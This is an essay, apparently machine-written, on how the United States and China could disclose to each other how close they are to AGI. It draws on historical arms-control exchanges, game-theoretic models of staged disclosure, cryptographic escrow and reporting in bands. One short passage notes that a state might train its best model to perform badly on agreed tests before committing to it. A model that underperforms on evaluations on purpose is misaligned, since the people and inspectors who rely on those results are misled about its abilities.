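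Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would enforce standards that made military systems recognisable, such as watermarks that others could verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols, but would not limit AI itself. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices, keep access to profitable markets or get public help with compliance costs. The standards could help rivals distinguish weapons from commercial products, but not judge how close anyone was to AGI, because a purely civilian system can still be the most capable in the world.

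Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, but think one covering only superintelligence might work. A project to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, so observing them would reveal nothing new. Until the project succeeded, no economy would depend on it. A state could also protect its secrets by keeping the project's computers away from those that run military AI.

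They add that verification need not be perfect, because they think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, a state gets 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

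That figure is low because, under the original payoffs, a state loses little by holding back alone. If a rival's superintelligence would be militarily decisive, being the only state to hold back might be worth −100 instead of 0, and the state would need to be 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. If a mutual race were nearly as disastrous, at −80, the state would still need to be 71 per cent sure. Verification would then have to be far better than under the original payoffs, though not perfect.

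The assumption that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project is also doubtful. It would be reasonable for a secret government programme with its own buildings, but the leading American and Chinese models come from companies that sell them to the public. A company may not know whether its next commercial model will cross the AGI threshold, so there may be no separate project for inspectors to find.

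Size may be a poor guide too. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across several sites or needed much less computing power. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about a seventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. If AI systems also do a growing share of the research, some of the work of building AGI will run on the same sort of machines used to answer customers' questions, and observers outside the building might not be able to tell the two uses apart.

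Even if inspectors could recognise a project, they could only confirm that a state was observing a ban on superintelligence. To confirm a state's claim that it was eighteen months from AGI, they would have to see its best model and judge how fast it was improving. A ban may therefore be easier to verify than a claim about how far away AGI is.

### Two exchanges between unequal rivals

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany discussed exchanging information about the warships they were building. Britain had the stronger navy, and Germany was trying to catch up, with its building plans set out years ahead in a published law. In the winter of 1908 to 1909, the British Admiralty found signs that Germany was ordering ships and gathering materials ahead of schedule. It warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the most powerful type of battleship, by the spring of 1912.

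Berlin replied, correctly, that it would have 13, and not until late that year. Germany had nine ships in service that spring and 13 by the end of the year, counting battlecruisers, as these estimates did. But Britain could not check the claim in 1909 and approved eight new ships in a single year.

The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed that Britain and Germany let each other's naval attachés visit their shipyards to see how far construction had advanced. Germany was reluctant at first, but in 1910 and 1911 the two governments negotiated over a regular exchange of details about new ships. The talks lapsed amid the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and the exchange never began.

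Britain feared that Germany would secretly speed up its shipbuilding, while Germany feared that Britain would use the information to outbuild it, or to attack while the German fleet was large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. Many Germans remembered that the British navy had seized Denmark's fleet at Copenhagen in 1807, and Britain's senior admiral, John Fisher, had suggested to the king that Britain do the same to Germany's.

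The same information would also have been worth different amounts to each side. Britain already knew Germany's long-term plans from the published law and wanted to see what was happening in its shipyards. Germany could learn less about Britain's plans in advance, because Parliament voted on new ships every year.

This episode complicates Coe and Vaynman's claim that large warships were easy to monitor from outside. A hull on a slipway is hard to hide, but the British were alarmed about orders, guns and armour for ships whose hulls did not yet exist. Unreleased models are similarly hard to monitor from outside today.

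The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged figures on their forces in 1979 as part of the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. In earlier talks, both delegations had used American estimates of Soviet forces. This time the United States insisted that the Soviet Union provide its own figures. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, reportedly told his American counterpart, Paul Warnke, that doing so had repealed 400 years of Russian history.

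Each government declared how many weapons it had on the day the treaty was signed, June 18, 1979.

| Type | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine-based missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

Moscow feared that giving up its traditional secrecy would help American intelligence and lead to further demands. Washington feared that without agreed figures the two sides would later argue over which weapons the limits covered. The Soviet Union had more launchers but the United States had more warheads, so neither was simply the laggard.

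The exchange was possible largely because it revealed little. Each side could already count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, so it could check the declared totals and learned few secrets from them. The declarations did not cover missile accuracy, the number of spare missiles in storage or the total number of warheads. The exchange did not create lasting trust either. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the US Senate never approved the treaty.

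An equivalent exchange about AI might cover the number of chips in the other side's large data centres that each side has already found. It would probably leave out the abilities of each side's best unreleased model, just as the 1979 exchange left out the accuracy of the missiles.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share

The United States and China have agreed to share some information about the dangers of AI, but no public account of their talks mentions their distance from AGI. In September 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would hold a formal dialogue and set up an "incident line" for AI accidents. He also wanted them to agree on which dangers mattered most, and gave uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as examples, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

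Trump and Xi approved the incident channel at their summit in Washington that week. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House promised an exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI by November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

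In his November 10 speech, Bessent described an exchange of good practice that would cover testing advanced models and keeping people in control of them, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The two sides would share methods, but Bessent did not say that either would share its test results.

A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

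Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

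The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of operation, but he has not said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation.

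On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had yet explained how the military understanding would work. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

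| Subject | Status at the end of November 2026 | What it could reveal about distance from AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | Both sides have agreed to set up a channel | Occasional hints, if an incident shows what a system can do |
| Methods of testing models | Bessent expects an exchange | Little, unless the two sides also share results |
| The leading dangers of AI | Bessent wants both sides to agree on a list | Little |
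| Human control of military decisions | Bessent has described an oral understanding | Nothing |
| Joint guardrails | Trump has announced them without details | Unknown |

The incident channel applies the same rules to both countries, but one may learn more from it than the other. If the United States meets new dangers first and reports them honestly, China may learn more than it reveals. Each country will also send warnings when something goes wrong, so the two cannot time their disclosures to match.

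The exchange on testing could matter more in the long run, because common tests would make it easier to compare the two governments' estimates of their distance from AGI. But the governments would have to keep some test questions secret from developers, and CAISI would have to decide whether to show its private software test to Chinese officials.

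## Does disclosure in stages remove the asymmetry?

In phased disclosure, two states exchange information in stages and move to the next stage only if both complied with the last. If one cheats, the other has given away only what it disclosed up to that point. But stages do not reduce the total a state loses by disclosing honestly. In the example from the previous section, the laggard would lose 30 points of bargaining power in a perfectly timed exchange and gain information worth 15. If the two states split that exchange into ten equal steps, the laggard would lose 3 points and gain 1.5 at each step, so it would refuse to take the first.

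The stages need not be equal, though. A laggard might take part in a first stage where it loses 2 points and gains 5, then leave before a later one where it would lose 20. Disclosure in stages can therefore start an exchange that would never happen all at once, but the states may not complete it.

### Why small steps can work

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) models a long partnership in which neither partner knows whether it can trust the other. The partners decide together how much is at stake, and each decides alone whether to cooperate or betray. In the equilibrium Watson studies, they begin with low stakes, so the victim of an early betrayal loses little, and a partner that cooperates can expect larger gains later.

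The stakes also have to rise slowly, as *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) explains in a related model. Suppose a state earns the stakes of each stage by cooperating. An untrustworthy state can instead earn four times the stakes by betraying the other state, for example by lying or using what the other side reveals to plan an attack, but this ends the exchange. After each stage, there is also a 50% chance that the exchange collapses for an unrelated reason.

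If 10 points are at stake, the untrustworthy state can earn 40 by betraying now. If it waits, it earns 10 now and has an even chance of reaching the next stage. If 12 points are at stake there, betraying then would earn 48, so waiting is worth 10 + 0.5 × 48 = 34. The state therefore betrays at once, when it can do little damage. If 20 points are at stake at the next stage, waiting is worth 50, so the state behaves well at first and betrays when twice as much is at stake. In this example, the state gains by waiting whenever the stakes rise by more than half from one stage to the next.

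A trustworthy state might gain only 1.5 times the stakes by betraying its partner. Even if the stakes stayed at 10, it would earn 15 by betraying and an average of 20 by cooperating until the exchange ended. Hua and Watson find that starting small makes cooperation possible even when the partner is probably untrustworthy. In Watson's earlier model, the stakes rise faster when both partners have doubts than when only one does, which is mildly encouraging for Washington and Beijing.

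In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) tested the idea by having people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. Players used a small first round to build cooperation. They cooperated more when they had chosen the small start than when the experimenter imposed the same stakes. A disclosure schedule that both governments negotiate may therefore work better than one that either government imposes, though players in a laboratory have far less to lose than states.

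The relationship in Hua and Watson's model can continue indefinitely, but a disclosure schedule has a last stage. After that, there are no more exchanges to lose, so even the trustworthy state in the example would do better by betraying. To prevent this, the two states would have to follow the last stage with regular updates or some other benefit that either could withdraw.

### Losses that add up

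Because a state cannot take back what it has disclosed, its losses add up from stage to stage. Its rival can also combine the disclosures, so facts that each seem harmless may together show how close the state is to AGI.

States will begin with the least dangerous facts because they trust each other least at the start. The most dangerous fact, the leader's distance from AGI, will therefore come last, when the leader is also closer to AGI. The laggard's good conduct up to that point is weak evidence of what it will do next, because earlier disclosures, such as the leader's chip count, gave it little reason to attack. The large jump in stakes at the final stage would also lead an untrustworthy partner to behave well until then.

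Either state may also leave the exchange once it has learned enough. A laggard that only wants to know whether the leader is within a year of AGI has no reason to stay once it can tell from the test results. A leader might leave sooner if a count of the laggard's chips shows that it cannot train a competitive model.

### The Baruch Plan and who should go first

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the stages in a plan to control atomic energy. That March, the American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* proposed an international authority that would take control of raw materials first, then industrial production, and finally explosives. The plan allowed the United States to disclose what it knew in stages (CIA archive copy) and did not require it to stop making bombs as soon as the plan began (Nuclear Museum copy).

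Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14. In his speech, published by the Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that once an adequate system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. At first it would disclose only what other countries needed to understand the proposal, and more after they ratified the treaty. One of the authority's first tasks would be to obtain complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. No country could use its veto to protect a violator.

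Under the order set out in Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and admit inspectors while the United States still had atomic bombs. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. A parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records the later complaint that Baruch's plan "postponed everything essential".

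Both sides' concerns were reasonable. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it could not have been sure that Moscow would then admit inspectors. If the Soviet Union had opened up first, it would have shown a nuclear-armed rival where its mines and factories were, and could not have hidden them again. The United States could have built new bombs if the agreement had collapsed, so its disarmament would have been easier to reverse than the Soviet Union's disclosure.

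A better order of stages might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers, which show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. In December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it never took effect.

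### Chemical weapons: general data, then details

The two countries later completed a two-stage exchange of information about chemical weapons, though the second stage was late and much smaller than planned. Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement for the exchange in Wyoming on September 23, 1989, hoping to prepare for a worldwide ban.

In the first phase, each side declared the total quantity of its chemical weapons, the types of chemical in them and the share already in munitions. It also declared where it made, stored and destroyed them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons*. The two sides then visited each other's facilities, but the host chose which ones, according to the organisation's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They finished this phase in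 February 1991.

The second phase consisted of an exchange of detailed data and inspections to check it. The exchange was due in spring 1992 but took place two years later, after Russia had succeeded the Soviet Union. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) attributes the delay to Russian concerns about cost, disputes over related agreements and poor coordination in Moscow.

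The original plan gave each side 15 inspections. In 1993 the United States agreed to reduce this to 10 and then to five, and to drop inspections of undeclared sites. This was partly to get the exchange moving, but the United States was also concerned about such far-reaching inspections and could not guarantee Russian inspectors access to private American facilities. Both countries therefore became less willing to continue as the exchange became more intrusive.

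Russia's declarations had gaps. The Soviet Union had declared 40,000 tons of chemical agents in the first phase, a figure that earlier American intelligence estimates and three Russian scientists contradicted. More seriously, the declarations omitted a new kind of nerve agent called Novichok. It was a binary agent, which forms when two less dangerous chemicals mix, and the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in the early 1990s that Moscow had secretly developed it. Russia jailed him, then dropped the charges in March 1994.

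The agreement required both sides to list any new binary agents they had produced, according to an American compliance report quoted in Ford's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). In September 1994, the Senate committee noted that Russia had not yet admitted to such a programme. According to CISSM's slides, *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019), Russia did admit to it in talks with the United States that year, but described the work as legitimate. It never declared the agents under the worldwide ban, which took effect in 1997. Ford writes that Russia used one of them in a failed assassination in Britain in 2018, and that a British citizen died.

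A whistleblower revealed the secret chemical agent, which the staged disclosures had not. The written declarations were still useful because American officials could compare them with what he and others said, and the Senate committee could warn of the discrepancies before the Senate voted on the worldwide ban. A state could similarly report its chip count and its released models' scores accurately while leaving out one secret model that mattered more than everything it disclosed.

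### A declaration opened piece by piece

A state that discloses in stages can change its account between them unless it commits to the whole account at the start. The sealed declarations in the previous section commit a state to a single statement. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, extend the idea to a long declaration that a state can open one entry at a time. They had North Korea in mind, because a full list of its nuclear sites would also give the United States a list of targets.

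1. North Korea covers its map with a grid of 151,200 points and writes an entry for each, including those where it has nothing.
2. It computes a digest of every entry, combines the digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until only one digest remains.
3. It publishes that final digest, which fixes every entry without revealing any.
4. To disclose a site, it reveals that site's entry and the few other digests that inspectors need to recompute the final one. The inspectors check that the result matches, then visit the site.

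North Korea can also reveal an entry in its declaration in stages, perhaps giving the type of site first and the number of warheads there just before an inspection. If the United States suspects activity at an undisclosed site, it can send the coordinates, and North Korea can prove whether its declaration included the site. If the declaration left it out, inspectors can demand to see the site. This gives North Korea a reason to make its declaration complete.

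It matters a great deal who chooses the order in which sites are opened. Suppose a state declares 150 sites and 15 of the entries are false. If inspectors check 20 at random, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If the state chooses the order, it can leave the false entries until last, and inspectors will find none of them in the first 20. Philippe and colleagues recognise that random choice would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to begin with less sensitive sites or ones the Americans already know about.

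Random checks can also help a state that discloses alone. The UN research institute UNIDIR (2025) suggests that a state could publicly limit its missiles and periodically show that some of its silos are empty. A public random number generator would help select the silos, and satellites would photograph them.

An AI escrow might contain an entry for every large data centre and every finished model. Data centres would fit the scheme well, because a rival that sees a suspicious building can ask what the state declared about that site. A model isn't tied to a visible site, so a rival that doesn't suspect a hidden one exists can't ask about it. The entries would also go out of date quickly. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the declaration at regular intervals and linking each version to the last, so that a state can't later alter its earlier declarations. For AI, such a series would show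 how fast a state was progressing, which it may be more anxious to hide than its position on any one day.

### Learning only whether the gap is wide

Two states may only need to know whether the gap between them exceeds an agreed margin. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which was richer without revealing how much money either had. A solution to his problem would also let the states compare their gap with the margin without revealing how far either is from AGI.

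Two states could use 36 locked boxes, numbered for distances of 1 to 36 months from AGI, to test whether the gap between them is more than three months. If the leader is twelve months from AGI, it puts a slip marked "yes" in every box numbered 16 or higher and a slip marked "no" in each of the rest. The laggard, which is eighteen months away, opens box 18 in private, a machine destroys the other boxes, and the laggard shows the leader the slip marked "yes". Both now know that the gap is more than three months, but the leader has not seen which box the laggard opened, and the laggard has not seen what was in the others. Cryptographers can do the same with encrypted messages instead of boxes.

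The laggard knows its own distance, so even this answer lets it work out that the leader is less than fifteen months from AGI. If the states repeated the exercise with different margins, six questions would be enough to identify any gap from 0 to 63 months, so they would need to limit how many they asked. Two bitter rivals would also learn from a "no" that they were nearly level, which is when danger is greatest in the racing models.

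As with sealed declarations, the main difficulty is getting both states to enter honest numbers. This method never reveals either number, so the laggard would have even less chance of noticing a lie.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a way for a state to prove that its warheads are within a treaty's limits while keeping sensitive details secret. The method combines sealed declarations with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. But even a correct proof covers only the warheads in the declaration, so it cannot show that the state declared them all.

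Distance from AGI is even harder to disclose in stages, because two honest forecasts may not be comparable. The states could compare computing power or test scores more reliably, but would learn less from them about when AGI will arrive.

### A three-stage schedule for AI

In a 2026 report on AI that automates AI research, the Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and that it tighten chip controls to extend the American lead. None of the report's 23 recommendations sets out the order in which two unequal countries should disclose information. The table shows one possible order and the likely effects of each stage.

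| Stage | What each learns | What each risks | Who has reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | The leader learns how short of chips the laggard is; the laggard learns how much capacity the leader has | The laggard risks tighter controls on its supplies; the leader risks little if it gives no locations | The laggard beforehand, or the leader afterwards if the laggard looks too weak to catch up |
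| Results on agreed tests, including tests of unreleased models | Each learns how good the other's best model is | The leader risks an attack if it looks close to AGI; the laggard risks worse terms if it looks far away | A leader near AGI, or a laggard that has exaggerated its progress |
| AI's role in AI research | Each learns whether the other may suddenly speed up | The leader risks an attack and the loss of research methods; the laggard risks sabotage if it is about to catch up | Mainly a leader near AGI |

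Computing power comes first because it is the easiest of the three to check and is already partly visible. The total should include chips rented abroad. For the test results, each state could seal a digest of its best model in advance, but it might first train that model to do badly on the tests.

The third stage would need a measure that both sides accept, and none exists yet. The two states might compare how much of their laboratories' computing power goes to AI systems doing research, and how often people have to correct those systems' work. Checking either figure could mean showing the other state research records, which would also contain techniques worth copying.

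Suppose a leader near AGI follows this schedule honestly. The laggard at first puts the chance that the leader is near AGI at 30 per cent, and will bomb the leader's data centres if its estimate rises above 40 per cent. If the states report the first two stages in broad ranges, the leader's computing total might be only 1.2 times as likely to come from a leader near AGI as from a distant one, and its test results only 1.25 times as likely. The laggard's estimate would rise to 34 per cent after the first stage and 39 per cent after the second. A research record four times as likely to come from a leader near AGI would then raise it to 72 per cent.

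A leader near AGI has a strong reason to stop after the second stage, but stopping would suggest that it is near. If every leader near AGI stopped there and only a quarter of distant ones did, the laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader is near AGI would rise to 72 per cent anyway. A leader this close should therefore not begin unless it can safely finish, or unless the agreement ends after the second stage for everyone. A leader far from AGI has reason to continue, because an honest research record would make the laggard less afraid.

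### Exact figures or broad bands

States could report ranges instead of exact figures at every stage. An exact count of 16,000 accelerators could help a rival work out how much damage a new export rule would do, while a range of 10,000 to 100,000 would help much less. Ranges also suit the precision of the evidence, since the AISI testers could only narrow the lag in hacking to between four and seven months.

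In the example above, bands kept the laggard's estimate below 40 per cent through the second stage. Exact test results could have raised it to 67 per cent at that stage if they were four times as likely to come from a leader near AGI as from one further away. In a close race, bands also make it harder for the laggard to tell that it could overtake by dropping a few precautions.

Which states are protected depends on where the boundaries between bands fall. In the earlier example of a state that is near AGI, midway or far from it, the initial probabilities were 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. If one band covers both near and midway states, the chance that a state in it is near AGI is 0.30 / 0.65, or about 0.46. A midway state would then be in danger at a threshold of 0.4, though it would have been safe had it proved its exact position. A band that covers midway and far states would protect the midway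 state but expose the near one.

A state whose exact figure would reassure its rivals also has reason to reveal it. If a leader 23 months from AGI announces its exact distance while others report only "12 to 24 months", rivals will suspect that the others are closer to 12. The agreement would have to forbid such extra detail, and that ban would be hard to enforce on American companies that publish their results.

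Crossing a boundary can also cause alarm. A leader thirteen months from AGI can truthfully report "12 to 24 months" now but will have to report "under 12" two months later. Its position will have changed little, but the announcement may look like a breakthrough.

### A schedule slower than the technology

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold over a year-long schedule. If the best model could do two-hour tasks when the states exchanged their computing totals, its successors could do sixteen-hour tasks by the end of the final stage. The Institute for Progress cites a slower doubling time of seven months, but the length would still more than triple in a year. Nobody knows how task length relates to distance from AGI, but if the leader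 correctly judged that it was twelve months away at the start, it would reach AGI as the schedule ended.

Fast progress also makes it harder to keep each stage small. In the first example, the stakes could rise by at most half at each stage without encouraging an untrustworthy state to wait. At the rate of May 2026, task length doubles every four months. If information about a model becomes twice as valuable with each doubling, stages four months apart would exceed that limit even if each covered the same information. Monthly stages would keep the rise to about 19 per cent, but inspectors might struggle to work that fast. The detailed data exchange on chemical weapons was two years late, which is long enough for six doublings.

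Governments could save time by preparing before they exchange anything. They could agree on the tests and counting rules, seal their declarations and build the inspection equipment while AGI still seems distant. Some of the Institute for Progress's recommendations would help, including testbeds for AI hardware and a data centre built to be fully verifiable.

The institute also suggests slowing particular kinds of automated AI research only if they pass agreed danger thresholds. States could time their disclosures the same way. For example, the third stage could start when AI does half of either side's AI research, instead of on a fixed date. But a leader that announced it had reached that point would already reveal much of what was being held back for the third stage.
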